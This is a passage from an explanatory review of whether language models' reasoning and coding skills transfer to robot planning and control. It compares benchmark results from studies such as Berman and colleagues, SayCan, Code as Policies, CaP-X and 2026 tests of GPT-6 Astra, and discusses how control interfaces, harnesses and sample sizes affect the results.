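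The thesis also tested reasoning budgets of 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 tokens. Gemini did not keep strictly to these limits and sometimes wrote more than 15,000 tokens, so the analysis groups attempts by the number of tokens used. On the hardest task, with only the goal stated, success was 10.5% below 10,000 tokens, 39.6% between 10,000 and 15,000, and 21.8% above 15,000. With a detailed route, success fell from 44.7% to 30.0% and then 11.1% across the same ranges.

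A model tends to write more when a problem is hard for it, so difficulty can cause both the length and the failure. These figures therefore do not establish that longer reasoning first helps and then harms. Difficulty may also explain another pattern in the thesis. On the hardest task, attempts without any phrase such as "I made a mistake" succeeded 94.6% of the time, while attempts with three such phrases succeeded 7.1% of the time. An experiment on reasoning budgets has to impose the limits and compare all the attempts made under each one, as Anthropic did with robot control.

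### Questions about what a robot sees

The tests discussed so far described the scene in words. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoMER, a benchmark of 1,112 questions about images and videos, most of them recorded by robots. In one video, a robot in a supermarket is holding an onion, and the model has to work out that the next step is to put it into the plastic bag in the trolley. FoMER scores both the final answer and the reasoning behind it.

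The comparison doesn't include a matched pair of reasoning and non-reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an unusual advantage because it wrote the questions and answers for three of the ten collections, which people then checked. On the other seven, the unweighted average of the final scores is 60.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.1% for o4-mini, 53.8% for Qwen and 48.0% for Grok 4. Gemini, o4-mini and Grok 4 are reasoning models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Qwen, an open model that isn't usually counted as a reasoning model, scored below the first two and above Grok 4.

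Visual input mattered more. On the questions with videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9% when it received only the middle frame, 63.0% with eight frames and 69.6% with the whole video. On a sample of 50 questions marked by people, human volunteers scored 84% and Gemini scored 65%.

Models that scored higher for reasoning didn't always give better answers. On the full benchmark, o4-mini scored higher than Gemini for its reasoning (76.3% against 72.3%) but lower for its final answers (58.1% against 60.6%). GPT-4o scored the reasoning by comparing each explanation with a reference explanation that Qwen wrote and people checked, so higher scores may partly reflect a familiar way of explaining.

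### The same models on maps and images

*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on text and image tasks. The paper describes this as a comparison of newer and older models, but the newer ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are also reasoning models, unlike the older ones (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). In the map tasks, the models had to draw a route around obstacles on a grid of text characters. In the image tasks, they saw frames from a short walk and had to decide which way the camera had turned, or which of two pictures filled a gap in the sequence. The last task described a fire in words and asked which way to go, while mentioning important thesis materials elsewhere in the building as a distraction.

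| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text map | 80% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Hard text map | 0% | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| Direction of turn, from images | 50% | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| Missing frame, from images | 54% | 92% | 12% | 68% |
| Fire, with a distraction | 98% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The newer models did far better on the hard map, where the older ones failed every time. In identifying the direction of a turn, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, and the two Gemini models scored about the same as each other. Han and colleagues found that most models answered "right" whichever way the camera had turned. Reasoning would not correct this error if the model had misread the images to begin with.

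Newer models also failed in ways their predecessors did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash on the easy map, and in the fire scenario it sent people towards the thesis materials in 32 of 100 attempts. Each model tried the same map or fire scenario 100 times, so a score of 67% measures how reliably it handled one problem and is weak evidence of how it would handle other fires.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as tasks become physical

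These studies seem to suggest that reasoning models have a large advantage on text tasks, which shrinks when tasks involve household settings or camera input. The next table tests this by comparing GPT-4o with a later OpenAI reasoning model wherever possible. The last column gives the share of the non-reasoning model's failures that the reasoning model avoided, because a 4-point lead means more when only 15 points were left to gain than when 60 were.

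| Task | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Lead in points | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | GPT-4o, 35.5% | o1-preview, 97.8% | 62 | 97% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | GPT-4o, 0% | o1-preview, 52.8% | 53 | 53% |
| Hard text map | GPT-4o, 0% | GPT-5, 100% | 100 | 100% |
| Delft grid | Flash-Lite, 22.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.5% | 30 | 38% |
| PARTNR, average | GPT-4o, 85% | o3-mini, 89% | 4 | 25% |
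| Missing frame | GPT-4o, 54% | GPT-5, 92% | 38 | 83% |
| Direction of turn | GPT-4o, 50% | GPT-5, 64% | 14 | 28% |

Reasoning models' advantage varies a great deal, but it doesn't consistently shrink or grow as tasks become more physical. The lead in points and the share of failures avoided are both smallest on PARTNR, where the model receives no images, so perception can't explain that result. Feedback from the simulator may explain it, and so may the choice of model, since o3-mini is a small, cheap reasoning model. GPT-5 kept most of its advantage on the missing-frame task, which requires images.

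The comparison within Han and colleagues' study is fairer because the models stay the same. The reasoning model's advantage there was smaller on both image tasks than on the hard map. But the tasks differ in more than their medium. A route has to be right at every square, whereas a two-option question can be answered correctly by luck. A harder map or an easier video would also have changed the gap. To isolate the effect of perception, researchers would have to test both models on the same problem in both forms, such as a cluttered table described in a written list and shown in a photograph.

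The studies also can't establish how the advantage changes when a plan has to be carried out physically. In PARTNR, a command to pick something up includes the grip, so the model doesn't have to control it. The Delft study scored routes on a grid, and models answered the robot questions in words. A reasoning model's lead on any of these tests could disappear or grow if its commands had to move a real robot arm.

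## How results depend on the way a model is connected to a robot

A language model with no robot training can sometimes pick up a plate and put it on a stove, but how often it succeeds depends heavily on the commands it can use. To test whether the strengths of language models transfer to robotics, Berman and colleagues gave twelve models control of several robot bodies through different control interfaces. Their results also bear on what happens to a good plan when the model has to carry it out, a question the planning tests leave open.

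### Bodies and control interfaces

The simplest systems were simulations of a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot, and the pinball-like game TwinFlipper, in which the model tries to keep a ball in the air. The researchers also simulated two legged robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints and the humanoid Unitree G1 with 29. A simulated seven-joint arm, fixed in place, did kitchen chores adapted from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. The researchers also tested a real Go2 in an office.

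| Control interface | What the model produces | What acts between its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One torque, force or gripper movement at a time | Nothing |
| Python controller | A program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
| Policy that the model trains | A reward function, a network design and a training schedule | The network that results |
| Supervision of a pretrained policy | Steering commands, or corrections to proposed movements | A network that other people trained |

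Balancing a pendulum shows how much the choice of interface changes the problem. Under direct control, the model has to choose a new torque at every step. With a Python controller, it can write a standard rule once:

$$\tau = -k_p\,\theta - k_d\,\dot{\theta}$$

$\theta$ is the pendulum's angle from upright, $\dot{\theta}$ is how fast that angle is changing, and $\tau$ is the torque. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the rule responds to the angle and to its rate of change. If the pendulum leans right, the torque pushes it left, and pushes less hard once the pendulum is swinging back. The computer applies the rule many times a second without calling the model again. The model only has to use a little control theory and choose two numbers, which is much closer to a mathematics or programming exercise than to physically balancing a pendulum.

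### Direct commands, written controllers and trained policies

Anthropic normalizes its results and averages them into one composite score, which covers every body and task except steering a legged robot through a pretrained policy. The score ranges from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the normalization, 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks.

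Success rates were much lower when models controlled the arm directly, ranging from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview scored highest, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts. After each movement, the model received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. Newer models usually got further before failing. For example, Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than Opus 4. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

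Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, whether they set the torques directly or wrote a controller. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote controllers that were about as good, but did far worse when they had to set the torques themselves. A model can therefore be skilled at writing controllers without having much skill at direct control. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

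Training a policy was usually harder than writing a controller. On the toy tasks, nearly all models did worse when they had to train a policy, probably because they had to design the reward and the training environment and manage long training runs. GPT-5.4 was the exception on TwinFlipper, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy, although it did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. A ranking of models based on one interface can therefore be wrong for another.

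Much of the progress between model generations on the toy tasks came from retries. On average, first attempts were similar across models, with Opus 4 and 4.1 slightly ahead on some tasks, but newer models improved much more over later attempts. Improving over repeated attempts resembles debugging a program, a skill that training on code might well improve, but it helps only when the environment allows another attempt.

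Anthropic made six of the twelve models and has an interest in showing that each new one is better than the last. It also chose the tasks and how to average the scores. But every model received the same prompts for a given interface, and the study includes results unfavorable to Claude, such as GPT-5.4's success on TwinFlipper. Anthropic had not released the code when it published the study, so outsiders could not yet repeat the tests.

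### Supervising a policy that already works

Every language model succeeded much more often on the kitchen tasks when MolmoAct, a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, proposed a movement at each step. The language model could then accept, adjust or replace that movement.

All of these combinations still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview reduced MolmoAct's performance more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overrode good proposals too often. The skill in this case came from the policy, so a high score through this interface is weak evidence of the language model's ability unless the policy's own score is reported beside it.

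To test whether a language model could help a failing policy, the researchers created three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some success, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Each model had 36 attempts, so one success raises its success rate by almost 3 percentage points.

Older Claude models followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often on tasks MolmoAct couldn't do as on tasks it could, which suggests that they weren't evaluating the proposals at all. Newer Claude models followed MolmoAct less when it was failing. The measure is crude, though, because the researchers counted a proposal as followed only when the model copied all seven numbers exactly, so a tiny correction counted the same as a different movement.

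### Planning a route from a map

In another group of tests, the model set the four-legged robot's speed and direction, and a pretrained policy moved the legs. Ten of the eleven tasks, such as finding a hidden red ball or getting through a maze, gave the model a camera view.

The remaining task removes the camera to separate planning from perception. The model gets an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and must write the complete sequence of commands before the robot moves, so it can't make corrections along the way. Models generally struggled at first, so reading a simple map correctly was not enough. Practice runs in the same hallway helped all of them. Mythos Preview did well after one, while the Opus models improved gradually over several.

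Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a longer and harder course even once after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a specific sequence and are not yet general planners.

That reading may be too harsh, because the task tests more than planning. A map doesn't show how far the robot travels after a command to walk forward for two seconds, or how sharply it turns, but practice can reveal both. Small errors also add up over a long course when there is no chance to correct them. A robot facing 3 degrees off course will be about half a metre to one side after 10 metres, which could be enough to hit a wall even if the planned route is perfect. Testing models on a different hallway from the one they practised on would show whether they had learned how the robot moves or merely memorized one sequence.

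### A cursor and a compass

When the camera was on, the main difficulty in steering was keeping track of where the robot was. A compass that reported the robot's heading in degrees helped every model configuration tested. Most other aids, such as colouring the image by distance, made little difference or did slight harm. A view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

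The corresponding aid for the arm was a cursor, a small red cross on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the cross and query the identity and distance of the object under it. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). The difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the network was the same in both conditions, it already had enough skill to complete many more of these tasks once it could get exact distances. Testing it only without the cursor would not have shown this.

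Perception is improving in newer models too. When the researchers replaced the images with detailed descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models did better. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they must have been getting useful information from the images that the descriptions left out.

The few trials with the real robot show how one wrong observation can make a sensible plan fail. Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table marked with a large blue X, but it steered the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, misjudged its position as safely to the left, and walked the robot into it.

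### Whether longer reasoning helped

Berman and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget, which had little effect on most results. Many of the differences were within the standard error.

| Tasks | Effect of a larger reasoning budget |
|---|---|
| Toy tasks with a Python controller | Newer models did worse, and older ones hardly changed |
| Legged robots with a Python controller | GPT-5.4 gained significantly, and no other model did |
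| Robot arm, with or without MolmoAct | Little change for Claude models, but a significant effect on Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 |
| Steering the four-legged robot | Little change for the Opus models, but a large spread for Mythos Preview |

Extra reasoning seemed to hurt performance on the arm tasks across all the models. The researchers suggest that newer models overcomplicated the toy tasks, and that long deliberation interferes with quick reactions on legged robots.

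The steering tests give the most precise figures, on a scale from 0 to 100. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4, a range of 2.6 points, whether it wrote no reasoning, had a reasoning budget of 20,000 tokens, or used the highest adaptive setting, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Opus 4.7's scores stayed within 4.0 points of each other. Mythos Preview's scores ranged over nearly 14 points, from 40.2 at the low adaptive setting to 54.1 at the highest.

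Those 14 points probably overstate how much reasoning helped. The low adaptive setting is an unusually poor baseline, since it gave the worst result for almost every model that had it, and it isn't the same as no reasoning. Each score also comes from only 100 trials across the eleven tasks, so its standard error could be as large as 5 points. Even so, Mythos Preview was the only model to gain as much from reasoning as from a perceptual aid.

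These findings don't count against transfer from mathematics, because training on mathematics could still have improved the commands or programs that the network produces without written reasoning. Berman and colleagues credit the large gains between generations to other skills, such as better vision, numerical consistency and an understanding of three-dimensional space, but they did not test how each model's training produced those skills.

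### From a list of skills to a program

Training on code has a more obvious connection to robotics than training on mathematics, because a robot's plan can be a program. The first influential systems that used programs as plans date from 2022, but one of their main predecessors used a language model only to choose from a list.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented that system, called SayCan. It had 551 trained skills, each with a short name such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, SayCan multiplied two estimates:

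$$\text{score} = p(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill will succeed} \mid \text{current state})$$

The language model estimated how useful each action would be. A separate network, called a value function, used the camera image to estimate the action's chance of success. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model rates "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the value function might give them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

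In a practice kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74% of them. In a real kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% but completed only 60%. The gap was wider for using drawers, a newly added skill. The robot completed only a third of 21 drawer requests even though every plan was correct, so better planning could not have improved that result.

The researchers also replaced their language model, PaLM, with an older one, FLAN, and kept the robot's skills the same. Correct plans fell from 84% to 70%, and completed tasks from 74% to 61%. This was early evidence that a better language model can improve a robot's performance. It doesn't show whether training on mathematics helps, because PaLM was about four times as large as FLAN and was trained on different data.

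SayCan could only use skills that someone had already trained, so it couldn't move an object "a bit to the right" unless one of those skills did that. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the language model write Python instead. To move a drink can a bit to the right, the program could close the gripper on it, read the gripper's position, add 10 centimetres to one coordinate and move the gripper there. It could also contain loops, such as one that keeps the robot moving until a camera detects an apple.

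One study compared three methods of arranging coloured blocks and bowls in a simulator. One was CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The other two used language models and worked from a few examples.

| Tasks | CLIPort | Plan in words | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar instructions and objects | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Several steps, new instructions and objects | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
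| Exact positions, familiar instructions and objects | 97.3% | Not applicable | 89.3% |
| Exact positions, new instructions and objects | About 0% | Not applicable | 62.0% |

The planner that used words couldn't attempt tasks such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, because they require calculated positions. A program can calculate those positions, so skill at code clearly helped a robot do something new. But the program relied on a function that could already pick up one object and put it on another. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are limited by the functions available and by what the vision software can describe.

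Many systems have followed this approach. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists some that coordinate several robots and others that use a language model to predict what robot code will do before it runs.

### Taking away the human-designed functions

If a person wrote the function that picks up and places objects, it is hard to know how much of the robot's success is due to the model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CaP-X* by changing the functions. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. Each model had 100 attempts per task in each setting.

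Lifting a red cube looks very different with the two kinds of function:

| Job | High-level functions | Low-level functions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a grip | Ask for a grip on the "red cube" | Outline the cube in an image, run a grasp planner on the depth data, and convert the result from the camera's coordinates to the robot's |
| Move the gripper there | Give the position | Calculate the joint angles that reach the position, then move the joints |
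| Lift | Close the gripper and give a higher position | Close the gripper, calculate new joint angles and move again |

In four settings, the model wrote one program and could not revise it. In the easiest, it had high-level functions and exact information from the simulator about every object. The second setting replaced the exact information with camera data. The third replaced the high-level functions with low-level ones, and the hardest also removed the examples of how to use them.

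Average success fell at every step from the easiest setting to the hardest. Programs that used low-level functions crashed more often, but crashes explain only part of the fall. Some ran without coding errors and still failed at the task. Those failures are the most relevant to transfer because they show that code can be correct without producing the correct physical behaviour.

In the hardest setting, no model matched programs written by people, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The comparison favours the people, because they were seven of the study's authors and could run and correct their programs as often as they liked, while the models had a single attempt. Simple tasks took the people a few hours, while inserting a peg or passing an object between arms took two to three weeks.

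### Recovering through feedback

Fu and colleagues then gave models feedback on what had happened and had them write another program, without resetting the scene. Most models improved even when the feedback was only the program's printed output and error messages. In one attempt at restacking cubes, the grasp function returned a point near the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 centimetres away. The model's next program checked for this mistake and, if it occurred again, used the cube's own position instead.

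Adding camera images to this feedback made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have had little training in reasoning about code and pictures of physical tasks together. Using a separate model to describe each change in words and judge whether the task was complete worked better than the original text feedback, with or without images. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its newer models did slightly better with images than with descriptions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and the descriptions in *CaP-X* also included a judgement about success.

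Feedback made up for the lack of high-level functions for Gemini 3 Pro. With low-level functions, usage examples and written descriptions of each change, the model did about as well as it did with high-level functions and the same descriptions. It also did better than in its single attempts with high-level functions. But feedback made attempts slower. Stacking cubes with high-level functions took about 20 seconds per attempt with one program, and nearly two minutes with repeated programs and descriptions.

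CaP-Agent0 is a fuller system built around these ideas. At each turn it generated nine candidate programs and combined them into one. It also had a library of nine functions, which Gemini extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, with no extra training of the models. But it could look again and retry, while the human-written programs ran only once. Its library also came from successes on the same seven tasks, so the functions suited the test unusually well.

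The system was much less reliable on 30 other tasks from a harder version of LIBERO. It succeeded in about 20% of attempts when the researchers moved the objects and 16% when they changed the instructions. The best VLA in the comparison succeeded in about 25% and 1%, respectively. Some of CaP-Agent0's failures began with perception errors, for example when its vision software confused a can of alphabet soup with one of tomato sauce. In others, the arm knocked objects over on its way to the target. *MobiAgent* (2026), which describes a rival system, found that a robot using CaP-X navigated reliably but had trouble grasping, though it ran only ten trials per task.

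Another experiment in *CaP-X* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model, to write robot programs. Although the model was built for programming, before this training it stacked one cube on another in only 4% of attempts. In one failed program, the robot moved to the green cube and opened its gripper without having picked up the red one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for working in a simulator raised the model's success at stacking to 44%. On a real arm, success rose from 12% to 76% (3 to 19 of 25 attempts).

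This is RLVR applied to a physical task, so it isn't transfer from ordinary code, but the low starting score shows that specialization in programming was not enough for a model of this size. The training carried over to a real arm partly because the program called the same functions there as in the simulator. The model never had to learn how to adjust joint movements from camera images.

### Transfer or a change of task

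If training on ordinary programming problems makes a model better at stacking cubes, that counts as transfer even when the only change is fewer mistakes in Python. But the reason for the gain helps predict what else will improve, since fewer mistakes in Python won't help a model that has to choose the gripper's next movement from an image.

One view is that programming a robot turns the task into writing code, which the model is already trained to do. Other software outlines the objects, finds a grip and calculates the joint angles, leaving the model with mostly a software problem. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, calls the link to the physical world the central bottleneck, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot's movements are continuous and uncertain.

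Some of the help that models give to robotics is ordinary software work. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team of non-roboticists with access to Claude took about half as long as a similar team without it. Before the experiment, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, and it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot. The same problem, which involves no movement planning, also delayed the team without Claude.

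However, a robot program can also contain a real plan. In one demonstration by Fu and colleagues, three cubes stood in a tower with green on top, yellow in the middle and blue at the bottom, and the instruction was to put blue on yellow. This is a Blocksworld problem with real cubes. The system worked out that it had to move the green cube aside first and then the yellow one, and its program followed those steps and checked the scene again after moving each cube. The task required putting the steps in the right order as well as knowing Python.

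An experiment could test whether training on code improves a model's planning or only its coding. One of two copies of a model would be trained further on ordinary programming problems, and both would then do the same chore through three interfaces: writing Python, choosing from named skills as SayCan did, and moving the gripper directly. If the trained copy did better only when writing Python, the gain would most likely be in coding. If it also chose better sequences of named skills, its planning would have improved as well. An improvement in moving the gripper would suggest a still broader gain.

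Neither Anthropic's study nor the main comparison in *CaP-X* can show which of these happens, because both used released models that differ in much more than their training on code. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 produced strong controllers but were weak at direct control, which fits the first possibility. It could also mean only that setting torques is so much harder that better planning would not yet make a visible difference.

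## General-purpose models against specialised robot models

In July 2026, specialised models were still far better at moving a robot arm. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the best general-purpose model in Berman and colleagues' tests completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks when it moved the gripper directly, while the specialised MolmoAct scored 86%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks several groups had connected it to simulated and real robots. On some benchmarks, it outscored every specialised model listed.

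The testers did not fine-tune Astra for these robots, though OpenAI may have used robot data in training it. Most of its competitors are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are much smaller because a robot needs its next movement quickly. One of them, Physical Intelligence's π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and produces a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for Astra run to trillions. These tests therefore compare a large, slow model with broad knowledge to small, fast models trained extensively on movement.

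### Semantic and precision tasks in RoboDojo

RoboDojo, a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua and other universities, has 42 simulated tasks. Some require exact movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Others involve only simple movements but require some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 model 50 attempts at each task. It compared their results with those of 40 policies on the public leaderboard, where DM0.5 was the best.

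| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Open tasks | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

Astra had the highest average, but DM0.5 did better in three of the five categories. The average gives each category equal weight, so DM0.5's near-total failure on open tasks puts it behind Astra. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. Understanding Robots also concludes that Astra's first place depended on the mix of tasks. RoboDojo has since listed agent-based systems such as Astra separately from VLAs and world models.

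Astra completed less than half as many long-horizon tasks as DM0.5, although these tasks require many steps and should favour a model that reasons well if planning skill transfers. Astra's planning may not be at fault, since one failed grasp can spoil a long task even when the plan is good. RoboDojo also scores partial progress, and Astra scored 21.45 out of 100 on long-horizon tasks, well above its completion rate of 8.25%. The difference between score and completion rate was similar for precision tasks (12.65 against 4.00%) but small for open tasks (34.36 against 31.00%). So on tasks that require more difficult gripper work, Astra often made some progress and then failed.

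These scores come from simulation. Unsafe actions halted the team's trials on a real robot.

### RoboLab and the choice of harness

NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 contains 120 simulated tasks that test visual recognition, understanding of relations between objects, and procedural reasoning. NVIDIA designed it partly to avoid testing models on scenes they had been trained on. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* explains that a high score in a familiar simulator may show only that the model memorised the setup.

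Astra's results on RoboLab-120 come from two harnesses and from a separate run in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which used two budgets.

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Astra, higher-scoring harness | 74.8% |
| Astra, separate run, ten times the standard budget | 69.2% |
| Astra, lower-scoring harness | 66.3% |
| Astra, separate run, standard budget | 57.1% |
| Best specialised model listed | 51.0% |
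| π0.5, the best VLA in the separate run's comparison | 28.0% |

All four results are above the best specialised score, so Astra's lead on this benchmark doesn't depend on one favourable harness, though its size ranges from 6 to 24 points depending on the harness. The totals don't show whether Astra's advantage lay in procedural reasoning, the part closest to task planning, or in recognising objects. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that answering this would require results for each task.

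The "best specialised model listed" may also not be the best that exists. Almost all the American models on public robot leaderboards come from organisations that release their models openly, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Understanding Robots points out that the newest systems from Generalist, Skild and Dyna have appeared mainly in company videos and blog posts. Astra may therefore have beaten only the best robot models that outsiders could test.

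### Combining Astra with a specialised policy

A robot can use a general-purpose model together with a specialised one. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robotics company Galbot (2026) tested Astra both alone and with learned policies. With the learned policy π0.5, Astra succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Astra could correct the target or get the gripper into position, and π0.5 could then handle the contact. The 48% can't be compared with Astra's 22.48% on the whole benchmark, because the tasks differ, and it doesn't show how much Astra added to what π0.5 could do alone.

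In Galbot's other tests, Astra's success varied with the type of movement. It completed 92% of instructions on a navigation benchmark and found the object in 82% of searches, although it took long detours. Astra and a learned policy together succeeded in 38.7% of attempts on tks that combined moving around with handling objects, and in five of ten trials with a dexterous hand. When Astra controlled such a hand directly, it had difficulty coordinating the contacts of several fingers. On 30 tasks with a simulated humanoid, where pretrained controllers moved the body, Astra beat the baseline methods on 13.

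Galbot concludes that there is a gap between making useful decisions about a task and controlling a body reliably. RoboDojo's categories support this conclusion. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reviews five early reports on Astra and warns that each concentrates on particular benchmarks or settings. The reports therefore give only a partial picture of what Astra can do.

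### Blocks, bowls and a puzzle piece

Simulated contact does not exactly match real contact, so even a few trials with physical arms matter. In tests by Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates robots, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of Robocurve, told Understanding Robots this was a "huge jump".

Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at a task with a puzzle piece. The piece has to fit, so it needs more precise placement than a block going into a bowl. This difference resembles the one between RoboDojo's semantic and precision tasks, although two tasks are not enough to confirm a pattern.

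Twenty attempts are enough to tell these two results apart. The Clopper-Pearson method, which NVIDIA recommends for robot tests, gives the range of true success rates compatible with an observed result. At the usual 95% confidence level, 19 successes in 20 fit a true rate anywhere from 75% to almost 100%, and 2 in 20 fit a rate from 1% to 32%. The ranges don't overlap, but the first is too wide to show whether Astra fails once in four attempts or once in a thousand, which an employer would need to know.

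Measuring a robot's success rate more precisely takes more time. In NVIDIA's example, a robot succeeds 90% of the time. After 70 attempts, the uncertainty range around that rate still spans 15 percentage points, and narrowing it to 4 takes about 1,000 attempts. When the start-up Pantograph compared Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots, 160 trials took a day and a half.

The large models were also slow. In another Robocurve test, the robot had to remove paper covering a bowl before putting the block in. Claude Opus 5 did this in seven minutes by controlling the robot directly, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

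### The same model with better controls

Much of that time is due to software rather than intelligence. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a harness experiment by Robocurve on one task, in which physical arms had to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to develop tools that let GPT-6.2 Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. With these tools, Astra's score rose from 66% to 97%.

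| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The improvement is probably due to the controls, since both versions had the same limit on calls to the model and Astra received no new training. The comparison can't separate the effect of adjustable speed from that of sending commands in groups. Ten attempts each is a small sample, but if the two sets of controls were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

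The savings are larger than they appear from the averages, because failed attempts also cost money. Each success cost about $329 with the original controls. With the new ones, it cost $12.72, or about $4.24 for each bottle stood upright, which is still expensive.

The harness is therefore a large confound in claims about transfer. It changed the result by 31 points, more than the 25-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's humanoid test. Training on code may also help indirectly, through the tools. A programming agent that writes better controls makes the robot more capable, even if the model operating it plans no better.

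Other work supports this. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) tested giving Astra reusable programs and a full specification of the robot's body. Both saved time without changes to the network. A person who has used the same robot arm for a year has similar advantages, and VLAs acquire some of them in training. A general model controlling an unfamiliar robot without such help therefore starts at a disadvantage.

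Success rates and costs on short tasks leave out much of what a business needs. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a leaderboard for one repetitive industrial job, moving items from one container to another with a robot arm. The leaderboard measures throughput, reliability and consistency over hundreds of runs. Its initial evaluation covered four VLAs, so it sets a standard for general-purpose models to meet but provides no evidence about them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that even specialised robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

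### A simulated humanoid at work

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) has tested several general-purpose models under the same conditions. In October it previewed AA-Robotics, which uses physical arms in its laboratory, and in November it previewed AA-Robotics-Sim, which uses a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The humanoid test has ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each one five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then gets ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

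The robot has three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Models direct it by writing and running code, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. They therefore don't have to solve the balance problem that defeated general-purpose models in July. Laurente-Ticong reports these scores, which include partial credit:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
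| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

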